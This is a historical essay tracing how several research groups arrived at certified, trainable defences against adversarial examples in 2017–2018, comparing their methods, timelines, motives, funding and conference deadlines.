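There is no known dated record of the Carnegie Mellon work from before 2 November, so the case for its independence rests on the short interval, the different mathematics and what the two groups wrote about each other. The Stanford group's account is the strongest evidence, because that group had the earlier claim and the most to lose if another group had copied its idea. Raghunathan and colleagues call the Carnegie Mellon paper "parallel and independent work" and claim to be first, together with Wong and Kolter, to demonstrate a certifiable, trainable and scalable defence for networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter also describe the two papers as concurrent.

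### What changed between versions

The groups were in contact soon afterwards, so the later versions of their papers are not independent. Raghunathan and colleagues write that Wong and Kolter's work appeared shortly after an initial version of their own paper, so they must have added their comparison with that work later. ICLR allowed this, since authors could revise a submission at any time. Wong and Kolter supplied one of the networks for the comparison.

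Carlini and colleagues, who had used Reluplex to find exact minimum distances, also gave unpublished figures to Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford. The Carlini group's 72-unit network misclassified six of ten test images at a budget of 0.05, although four of those six were wrong before any attack. The Stanford group used these figures as a rough comparison for its own network, which it had tuned for a budget of 0.1.

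The Carnegie Mellon paper also changed. Raghunathan and colleagues give its MNIST network's certified error as 5.7%, but the ICML version gives 5.82%, so Wong and Kolter probably revised the figure. They also switched the order of their names. Papers from early 2018 cite "Kolter and Wong", but the ICML proceedings list Wong first.

By December 2017, anyone working on robustness could easily have come across the idea of trainable certificates. Kolter gave a contributed talk on his paper with Wong at the NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, where the paper won the prize for best defence. Steinhardt chaired one of the other sessions. Goodfellow gave the invited talk immediately before Kolter's, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, spoke on verification later that afternoon. The DeepMind and ETH papers on certified training all came out after this workshop.

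### DeepMind: a follower with a different dual

In March 2018, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind built on the work of both earlier groups in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. In the final version, they credit both groups with the strategy of bounding the worst violation through a dual and accepting that some true properties will go unproven. They had also studied the Carnegie Mellon derivation closely, since they compare the two duals in an appendix and object in the main text that Wong and Kolter's backward pass turns a convex problem into a non-convex one.

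Dvijotham and colleagues describe their paper as complementary to the other two. Wong and Kolter and the Stanford group trained networks to be easy to verify, while the DeepMind group wanted to verify a wider range of networks and properties. But they also point out that their bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, so one could train a network by adjusting the weights and the multipliers together. They call this extension easy and leave it for future work.

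DeepMind published its training method about two months later. By then the idea of training on a dual bound had been public for more than half a year, and DeepMind's researchers had cited both papers that introduced it. They contributed the unconstrained dual and the learned verifier.

It is less clear that DeepMind already had its own verification method when the first training papers appeared. Its earliest known paper on the subject, from March 2018, came four months after Wong and Kolter's and cites it. The researchers may have started earlier, since citations show only what they knew when they finished the paper. But nothing in the public record shows a DeepMind bound from before November 2017.

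### ETH Zurich: its own verifier, and a debt for training

The ETH group has a much better claim to a verification method of its own. AI2 appeared in May 2018 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where review takes months, so Gehr and colleagues almost certainly submitted it before DeepMind's verification paper came out, and probably in 2017, at about the time of the first training papers. Their method came from abstract interpretation and did not depend on the convex duals used at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

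In the DiffAI paper, Mirman and colleagues credit Wong and Kolter with the first defence that trains networks on certified bounds, and call their own approach similar at a high level. This order matches the signed arXiv versions, where the Carnegie Mellon paper comes first, but not the order in which the papers became available to read. Nothing in AI2 suggests that the group was already planning to train on its bounds, since its transformers were poorly suited to training.

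Mirman and colleagues at ETH published DiffAI last, but they had submitted it by the ICML 2018 deadline in February, before DeepMind's March paper came out and three months before DeepMind's training paper did. By then, they had been able to read Wong and Kolter's paper for about three months.

ETH used interval training in DiffAI, and DeepMind used it in its constant verifier. ETH submitted its paper well before DeepMind published in May, about six weeks before DiffAI was presented. Unless there was private contact, the two groups probably arrived at interval training independently, though both already knew that one could train on a bound.

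The record therefore fits independent invention at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, followed by two groups that applied the idea to different bounds. ETH is harder to classify because its group already had a sound analysis and might have taken the small step to training without Wong and Kolter's example. Only dated drafts or code could show whether it had already begun. The best available evidence is Mirman and colleagues' own acknowledgement, which favours calling ETH a follower on training, though not on verification.

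### Other certified methods of the period

At least five other works from 2017 and 2018 gave guarantees against small changes to the input. Whether each one belongs in the count depends on what its guarantee covers and whether training improves that guarantee.

Hein and Andriushchenko came first, in May 2017, with *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They bounded how fast the margin can change near an input, as Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford later did. The Stanford group notes that Hein and Andriushchenko could compute their bound efficiently only for changes of limited Euclidean length. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty on the gradients, which encourages a good certificate but doesn't itself certify robustness, because it measures the slope at the training images rather than the largest slope near them.

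Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, also at Stanford, released *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* at the end of October 2017, for the same ICLR deadline. Their method is trainable, but its guarantee covers the average loss when an attacker shifts the whole data distribution by a limited amount. The attacker may change some images more than others within that limit, so the method does not certify individual images.

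In February 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced Lipschitz-margin training. The method limits how much each layer can amplify a change, multiplies these limits, and trains the network to keep its margins larger than the change in output that the product allows. It resembles the spectral bound that the Stanford group had used as a baseline, extended to deep networks. The certificates apply to individual images, but again for Euclidean changes.

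PixelDP, by Lecuyer and colleagues, also first appeared in February 2018. It adds random noise inside the network and derives its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a data analysis. In its published version, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* claims the first certified defence that both scales to large networks, such as Google's Inception network for ImageNet, and applies to any type of model. Lecuyer and colleagues train networks with the noise in place, but not on a bound like those the four groups used. PixelDP was the first form of randomised smoothing, and its main results concern input changes measured by Euclidean distance.

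Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin in April 2018. It certifies images against the same box of perturbations that the four groups used, and its bound is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's, though derived differently. But Weng and colleagues used it only to check networks that were already trained.

A Euclidean certificate covers a box with budget ε if its radius is at least ε√d, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner, where d is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so a budget of 0.1 requires a Euclidean radius of 2.8. A certificate for that box covers every Euclidean change of length up to 0.1, but not every change up to 2.8. The two kinds of result are therefore hard to compare, even on the same images.

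The count is four if it includes only groups that trained networks directly on a certificate for individual images against the box. Without the box requirement, Lipschitz-margin training would also count. Including every training method that comes with a robustness guarantee would add PixelDP, Sinha and colleagues, and Hein and Andriushchenko, which would bring the total to eight and move the start of the period to May 2017.

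## What pushed the groups toward the same idea

The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon groups trained networks on certificates within weeks of each other, apparently without contact, and the DeepMind and ETH groups followed within about eight months. Explaining this requires knowing why researchers wanted a trainable certificate, how they were able to build one, and why they did so in 2017 rather than in 2015 or 2020. Most of the likely causes explain only one of these.

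### Shared causes and imitation

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, 179 of which involved two discoverers. Merton thought many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person also fit the pattern, because researchers who see that someone has beaten them often abandon their own work without publishing it. He believed a discovery becomes likely once a field has both the problem and the tools.

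If shared conditions led the groups to develop certificates, researchers without contact should have reached them using whatever mathematics they already knew, and others should have nearly succeeded. If later groups imitated the first, their papers should have followed it by roughly the time the work takes, and should reuse choices the groups had no other strong reason to make. Each explanation may be right for some of the groups.

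In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn questioned whether such cases are really one discovery. He found that twelve people who had arrived at parts of the idea of energy conservation before 1850 had said quite different things, and that their work looks like one discovery mainly to readers who know the finished theory. His doubt applies less to the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon methods, even though one bounds a slope and the other uses a linear program, because the Carnegie Mellon group recognised the match immediately. Wong and Kolter compared their certified error with Stanford's in the first version of their paper, and later called the Stanford paper by far the most similar to their own. The doubt is stronger for the longer list of eight methods, some of which guarantee quite different things.

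### Broken defences

Three of the four groups said they wanted proofs partly because earlier defences had failed. Wong and Kolter wrote that attackers were in effect winning, and that anything less than a guarantee amounted to "security through obscurity". Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to end the arms race between attacks and defences, and gave the same reason for their second relaxation. At DeepMind, Dvijotham and colleagues warned that testing with a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

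ETH is the exception, because Gehr and colleagues don't say in their summary of AI2 that defences had failed. They start from the use of neural networks in safety-critical systems and from attacks on physical objects, and mention defences as one line of research. Their complaint is about verification, since no existing sound analyser could handle convolutional networks. All four groups express some form of concern about high-stakes uses, which makes it a more widely shared motive than the failure of defences. Raghunathan and colleagues, for example, thought that critical infrastructure such as internet routing would probably need certificates before it could rely on machine learning.

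The best-known set of broken defences was published too late to prompt the first certificates. On 1 February 2018, three days after ICLR announced its decisions, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The final version examines nine defences from papers the conference had accepted. Each defence was claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues.

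Each way of hiding the gradient had its own remedy:

- Some defences first put the image through a step with no useful slope, such as rounding its pixel values. If the step hardly changes the image, the attacker can run it normally and then compute the gradient as if the step had done nothing.
- Others altered the image or the network at random, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
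- A few ran a long calculation in front of the classifier, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through that calculation.

The ICML version of the Carnegie Mellon paper cites these results in its opening paragraph as one of the reasons for its method. Wong and Kolter added the citation in revision, since the first version came out in November 2017, three months before the results did. An introduction can therefore be a poor guide to what prompted the work. (Wong and Kolter also write that Athalye and colleagues were breaking gradient obfuscation while Mądry and colleagues were improving it, which is odd because Athalye and colleagues had found that Mądry's defence did not depend on obfuscation.)

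The work by Athalye and colleagues did appear early enough to have influenced DeepMind, whose two certificate papers both cite it. DeepMind researchers had also broken defences themselves, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, published in February 2018. Three of that paper's four authors, Uesato, O'Donoghue and Kohli, also co-wrote the predictor-verifier paper that Dvijotham and colleagues released in May.

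The failure of earlier defences explains why researchers wanted something better, but not why any of them chose certificates. Of the conference's twelve accepted defences, all written during the same arms race and for the same deadline, two had provable guarantees (Stanford's and the distributional method of Sinha and colleagues). Athalye and colleagues left both out of their study, along with a third that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network. Most researchers who had watched defences fail built another of the same general kind. Broken defences also don't explain the timing well, because Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation in July 2016, more than a year before the first trainable certificate.

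### The gap between verifiers and attacks

By the summer of 2017, exact verifiers could compute the worst case, but too slowly for use in training. Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacks, which might miss the worst case. A fast upper bound on the worst case would avoid both problems. Raghunathan and colleagues give these two shortcomings as their reasons for seeking one. Steinhardt presented the group's results in September, three months after Mądry's paper.

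Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had already trained networks on a similar min-max objective in 2015. Mądry and colleagues added good evidence that a network trained to minimise the objective could stay robust under strong attacks. This gave other researchers more reason to try to solve the inner maximisation problem properly.

The objective also came with a standard method, from a field called robust optimisation, which deals with decisions that must hold up when some of the data are uncertain. Suppose the inner maximum is a convex problem. Under mild conditions it has a dual, a minimisation over some new variables λ, with the same value:

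max over δ of L(θ, δ) = min over λ of D(θ, λ)

Substituting the right side for the left turns the whole objective into a single minimisation:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, δ) ] = min over θ and λ of D(θ, λ)

The inner maximisation over attacks is now gone, and one gradient method can adjust θ and λ together. For a neural network, however, the inner problem isn't convex. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that applying robust optimisation directly would leave the same intractable attack problem. The remedy is to relax the inner problem first, which cannot lower its maximum, and then take the dual. This gives an upper bound on the original objective.

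Three of the four groups proposed minimising a training objective over both the network's weights and the variables of a dual problem, while ETH trained without a dual. The first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper minimises over the weights and, for every training image, the free numbers α in the dual, though Wong and Kolter often fixed α in practice. Stanford's objective minimises over the weights and the numbers q. In March 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed minimising over the weights and the Lagrange multipliers, and in May they had a second network supply the multipliers.

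Robust optimisation explains much of the similarity between the first three methods. It had been available for years. Wong and Kolter cite a 2009 textbook on it and a paper from the same year that applied it to linear classifiers, and they describe their work as the next step in connecting it with adversarial examples. The difficult part was finding a relaxation of a neural network whose dual could be computed quickly enough during training.

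Other researchers had come close, as we would expect from Merton's account. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues published an efficiently computable certificate, but it required the network to be linear throughout the box around the image. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this condition failed for the networks and budgets they used. In 2017, Cissé and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which are trained with a limit on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. Wong and Kolter found that layer-by-layer bounds of this type were typically many orders of magnitude looser than their own. In May 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko had a certificate for Euclidean changes, but they trained on a substitute for it.

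Given those attempts, someone would probably have found a workable combination soon. The attempts are the best evidence for a shared cause, and their dates fit that explanation better than the dates of the broken defences do.

The certificates also required a different attitude towards verification. Someone who verifies a program usually takes the program as given. Raghunathan and colleagues referred to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide most interesting properties of arbitrary programs. Programmers can still write programs that a computer can verify, and the Stanford group argued that one could likewise train networks that are easy to verify. It noted that roboticists already used stability certificates to design controllers as well as to check them.

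### What each group already knew

In 2017 Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon was working on convex optimisation inside neural networks. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) introduced a layer whose output is the solution of a small quadratic program, and showed how to pass gradients back through that solution. That year Ali, Wong and Kolter also published a faster way to solve general convex problems. Writing an attack as a linear program and training on its dual was a fairly natural step for people with this background.

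At Stanford, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang released *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* in June 2017, four months before the group submitted its similarly titled paper on adversarial examples. The poisoning paper considers a defender who removes suspicious training examples and then fits a classifier. Its method gives an approximate upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause by adding a given share of bad data, and also produces an attack that often comes close to the bound. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% bad data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

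DeepMind's team had experience with both duality and verification. O'Donoghue, a co-author of the predictor-verifier paper, had helped write SCS, a widely used solver that works on a convex problem and its dual together. The faster method that Wong helped develop at Carnegie Mellon modified SCS, so the two groups were using some of the same mathematics before either had a certificate. Kohli, the last author of both DeepMind papers, had worked on exact verifiers with Bunel, Torr and colleagues. They released a comparison of such verifiers in early November 2017, within days of the first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper. So at least one of DeepMind's authors was working on verification before anyone had published a trainable certificate, although the comparison did not propose training on a bound.

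The ETH group's background differed most from the others'. Gehr and colleagues present AI2 as a way to bring decades of research on abstract interpretation to neural networks. Vechev had also recently published a faster polyhedra analysis with Singh and Püschel.

Swarat Chaudhuri, who co-authored AI2, had already worked on something close to certified training. In *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (2014), Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama took programs with missing numerical constants and searched for values that would make the programs provably correct. They smoothed the abstract transformers so that ordinary numerical optimisation could guide the search. Mirman and colleagues did roughly the same thing in DiffAI, with a neural network as the program and its weights as the constants. Chaudhuri did not co-author DiffAI, so the connection is only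 circumstantial. Still, the 2014 paper shows that program analysts could come up with the general idea without any interest in adversarial examples.

This earlier work explains why the four bounds look so different, which would be hard to explain if the groups had copied one another. It does much less to explain why the bounds all appeared in 2017 and 2018, because the methods were already decades old. Abstract interpretation dates from 1977, Goemans and Williamson's relaxation from 1995, and linear programming duality from before both.

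Automatic differentiation software records the steps of a calculation and works out how each weight affects the result. Working out the gradient of Carnegie Mellon's bound by hand would be laborious, because each layer's limits depend on those of the layers before it, but Wong and Kolter note that an automatic differentiation library can handle the entire calculation. Google had released such a library, TensorFlow, in late 2015, and PyTorch followed in early 2017.

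Better software and hardware made the experiments much more convenient, and so more likely, but a determined group could probably have done them a few years earlier. Theano, an older library, had offered automatic differentiation on graphics cards since about 2010. Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford trained with TensorFlow but had to add their own operation for the slowest step, computing the largest eigenvalue. The operation called a routine from SciPy, a general scientific package, and when that routine failed to converge, they fell back on a slower full decomposition of the matrix. Hardware was not a strict limit either. The first Carnegie Mellon network took ten hours to train, and would have taken days on a card several times slower.

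### Conference deadlines

Conference deadlines are much of the reason the papers appeared close together. The deadline for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) fell between those for ICML and NIPS.

| Deadline | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| ICLR, October 2017 | Stanford's gradient bound; Sinha and colleagues |
| ICML, February 2018 | Carnegie Mellon's first paper; ETH's DiffAI; Fast-Lin |
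| UAI, March 2018 | DeepMind's verification paper |
| NIPS, May 2018 | Carnegie Mellon's random projections; Stanford's second relaxation; ETH's DeepZ |

The two groups did this work closer together in time than the publication dates suggest. They submitted these papers to the same conference in May 2018, but the random projections were made public that month and Stanford's second relaxation not until November.

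Conference deadlines could have led groups to submit within days of each other when their work would otherwise have been finished a few months apart. They couldn't have closed a much larger gap, because the longest wait between deadlines in the table, from October to February, is about three and a half months. Deadlines also can't explain why 2016 produced no trainable certificate of this kind, since the same conferences had deadlines that year too, and they affect only people who already have something to submit.

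Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon, apparently did not submit to ICLR, so the date of their paper needs a different explanation. They may have released it early because Stanford's had just become public. The first version looks unfinished. It reports results only for small two-dimensional examples and MNIST, after just 20 passes over the data, with the default learning rate and no other tuning. In one place, a question mark appears instead of a citation to the Stanford paper.

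By the ICML version, the certified error on MNIST had fallen from 8.39% to 5.82% and the clean error from 2.93% to 1.80%. Training was about ten times as fast per pass, taking five hours for 100 passes instead of ten hours for 20. Wong and Kolter had also added three more tasks. These changes suggest that they could have waited to release the paper and chose not to. The evidence is circumstantial, and they may also have wanted something ready by early November for the December workshop where Kolter presented the paper. Rivalry could have changed only the release date, since six days were too few to develop the method.

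### Money and research agendas

Wong and Kolter acknowledge a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The award's number places it in the 2017 fiscal year, so the money was probably available by the time they did the work. These awards support early-career academics, and Wong and Kolter don't say in the acknowledgement what the project was meant to achieve, so the award isn't evidence that DARPA asked for certificates. GARD, DARPA's large programme on defending machine learning against deception, began only in 2019, so it is more likely to be a result of this research than a cause.

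The same acknowledgements thank Frank Schmidt, who worked at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, for comments on a draft. Schmidt later co-authored the random-projection paper. His involvement helps to explain the follow-up, but there is no sign that Bosch had a part in the original idea.

The Stanford group had funding for AI safety research before it produced its certificate. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave Liang a grant for a project on detecting failures and making AI systems robust. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with similar concerns, gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for AI safety research by Liang and three graduate students. Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which proposed a research agenda for the field that included robustness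 to unfamiliar inputs.

The Stanford group had a reason and the means to work on guarantees when most of the field was trying to improve accuracy, which may help explain why it began early. But safety funding supported many kinds of work, and neither grant's stated purpose was to certify networks against changed pixels.

A common funder is unlikely to explain why all four groups reached the same idea. Carnegie Mellon had defence money, Stanford had philanthropic money, DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, and ETH is a Swiss federal university. If funding did steer them the same way, it was because several funders had noticed the same problem, which again suggests that the state of the field was the underlying cause.

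### What the later groups took over

The earlier certificates also motivated the DeepMind and ETH groups. The predictor-verifier paper begins with adversarial examples and broken defences, but most of its argument for a new method concerns the limits of existing certificates. Dvijotham and colleagues present their method as avoiding the earlier restrictions on activation functions and depth, as well as the heavy computation. That argument depended on work that appeared after September 2017.

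The choice of experiments also shows the influence of earlier papers. Mądry and colleagues had used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. The Stanford group tuned its network for 0.1, and the Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind groups also reported results at 0.1. On SVHN, DeepMind used the budget of 0.01 that Wong and Kolter had chosen. Comparing results with published ones requires using the same budget, so we would expect these matches if the later researchers had read the earlier papers.

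The same reasoning slightly weakens the case that the Carnegie Mellon work was completely independent. The first version of its paper already used a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and compared the result with Stanford's 35%. Training took ten hours, so Wong and Kolter had enough time after seeing the Stanford submission to choose a matching budget and run the experiment. They may equally have chosen 0.1 earlier, since it is an obvious round number. Either way, the choice affects only the comparison and gives little evidence of where the method came from.

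Both DeepMind papers came out within seven months of the first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper. That timing fits imitation well, since a group that already knew duality could plausibly have worked that fast. But imitation doesn't explain everything even in DeepMind's case, because the group derived its own dual and brought its own experience of breaking defences.

ETH's case is harder to explain. Its researchers may already have been moving from verification towards training when Wong and Kolter's paper reached them, which would make this an example of the interrupted discovery that Merton described. The paper may instead have given them the idea. They would have cited it in either case, so the citation doesn't show which happened.
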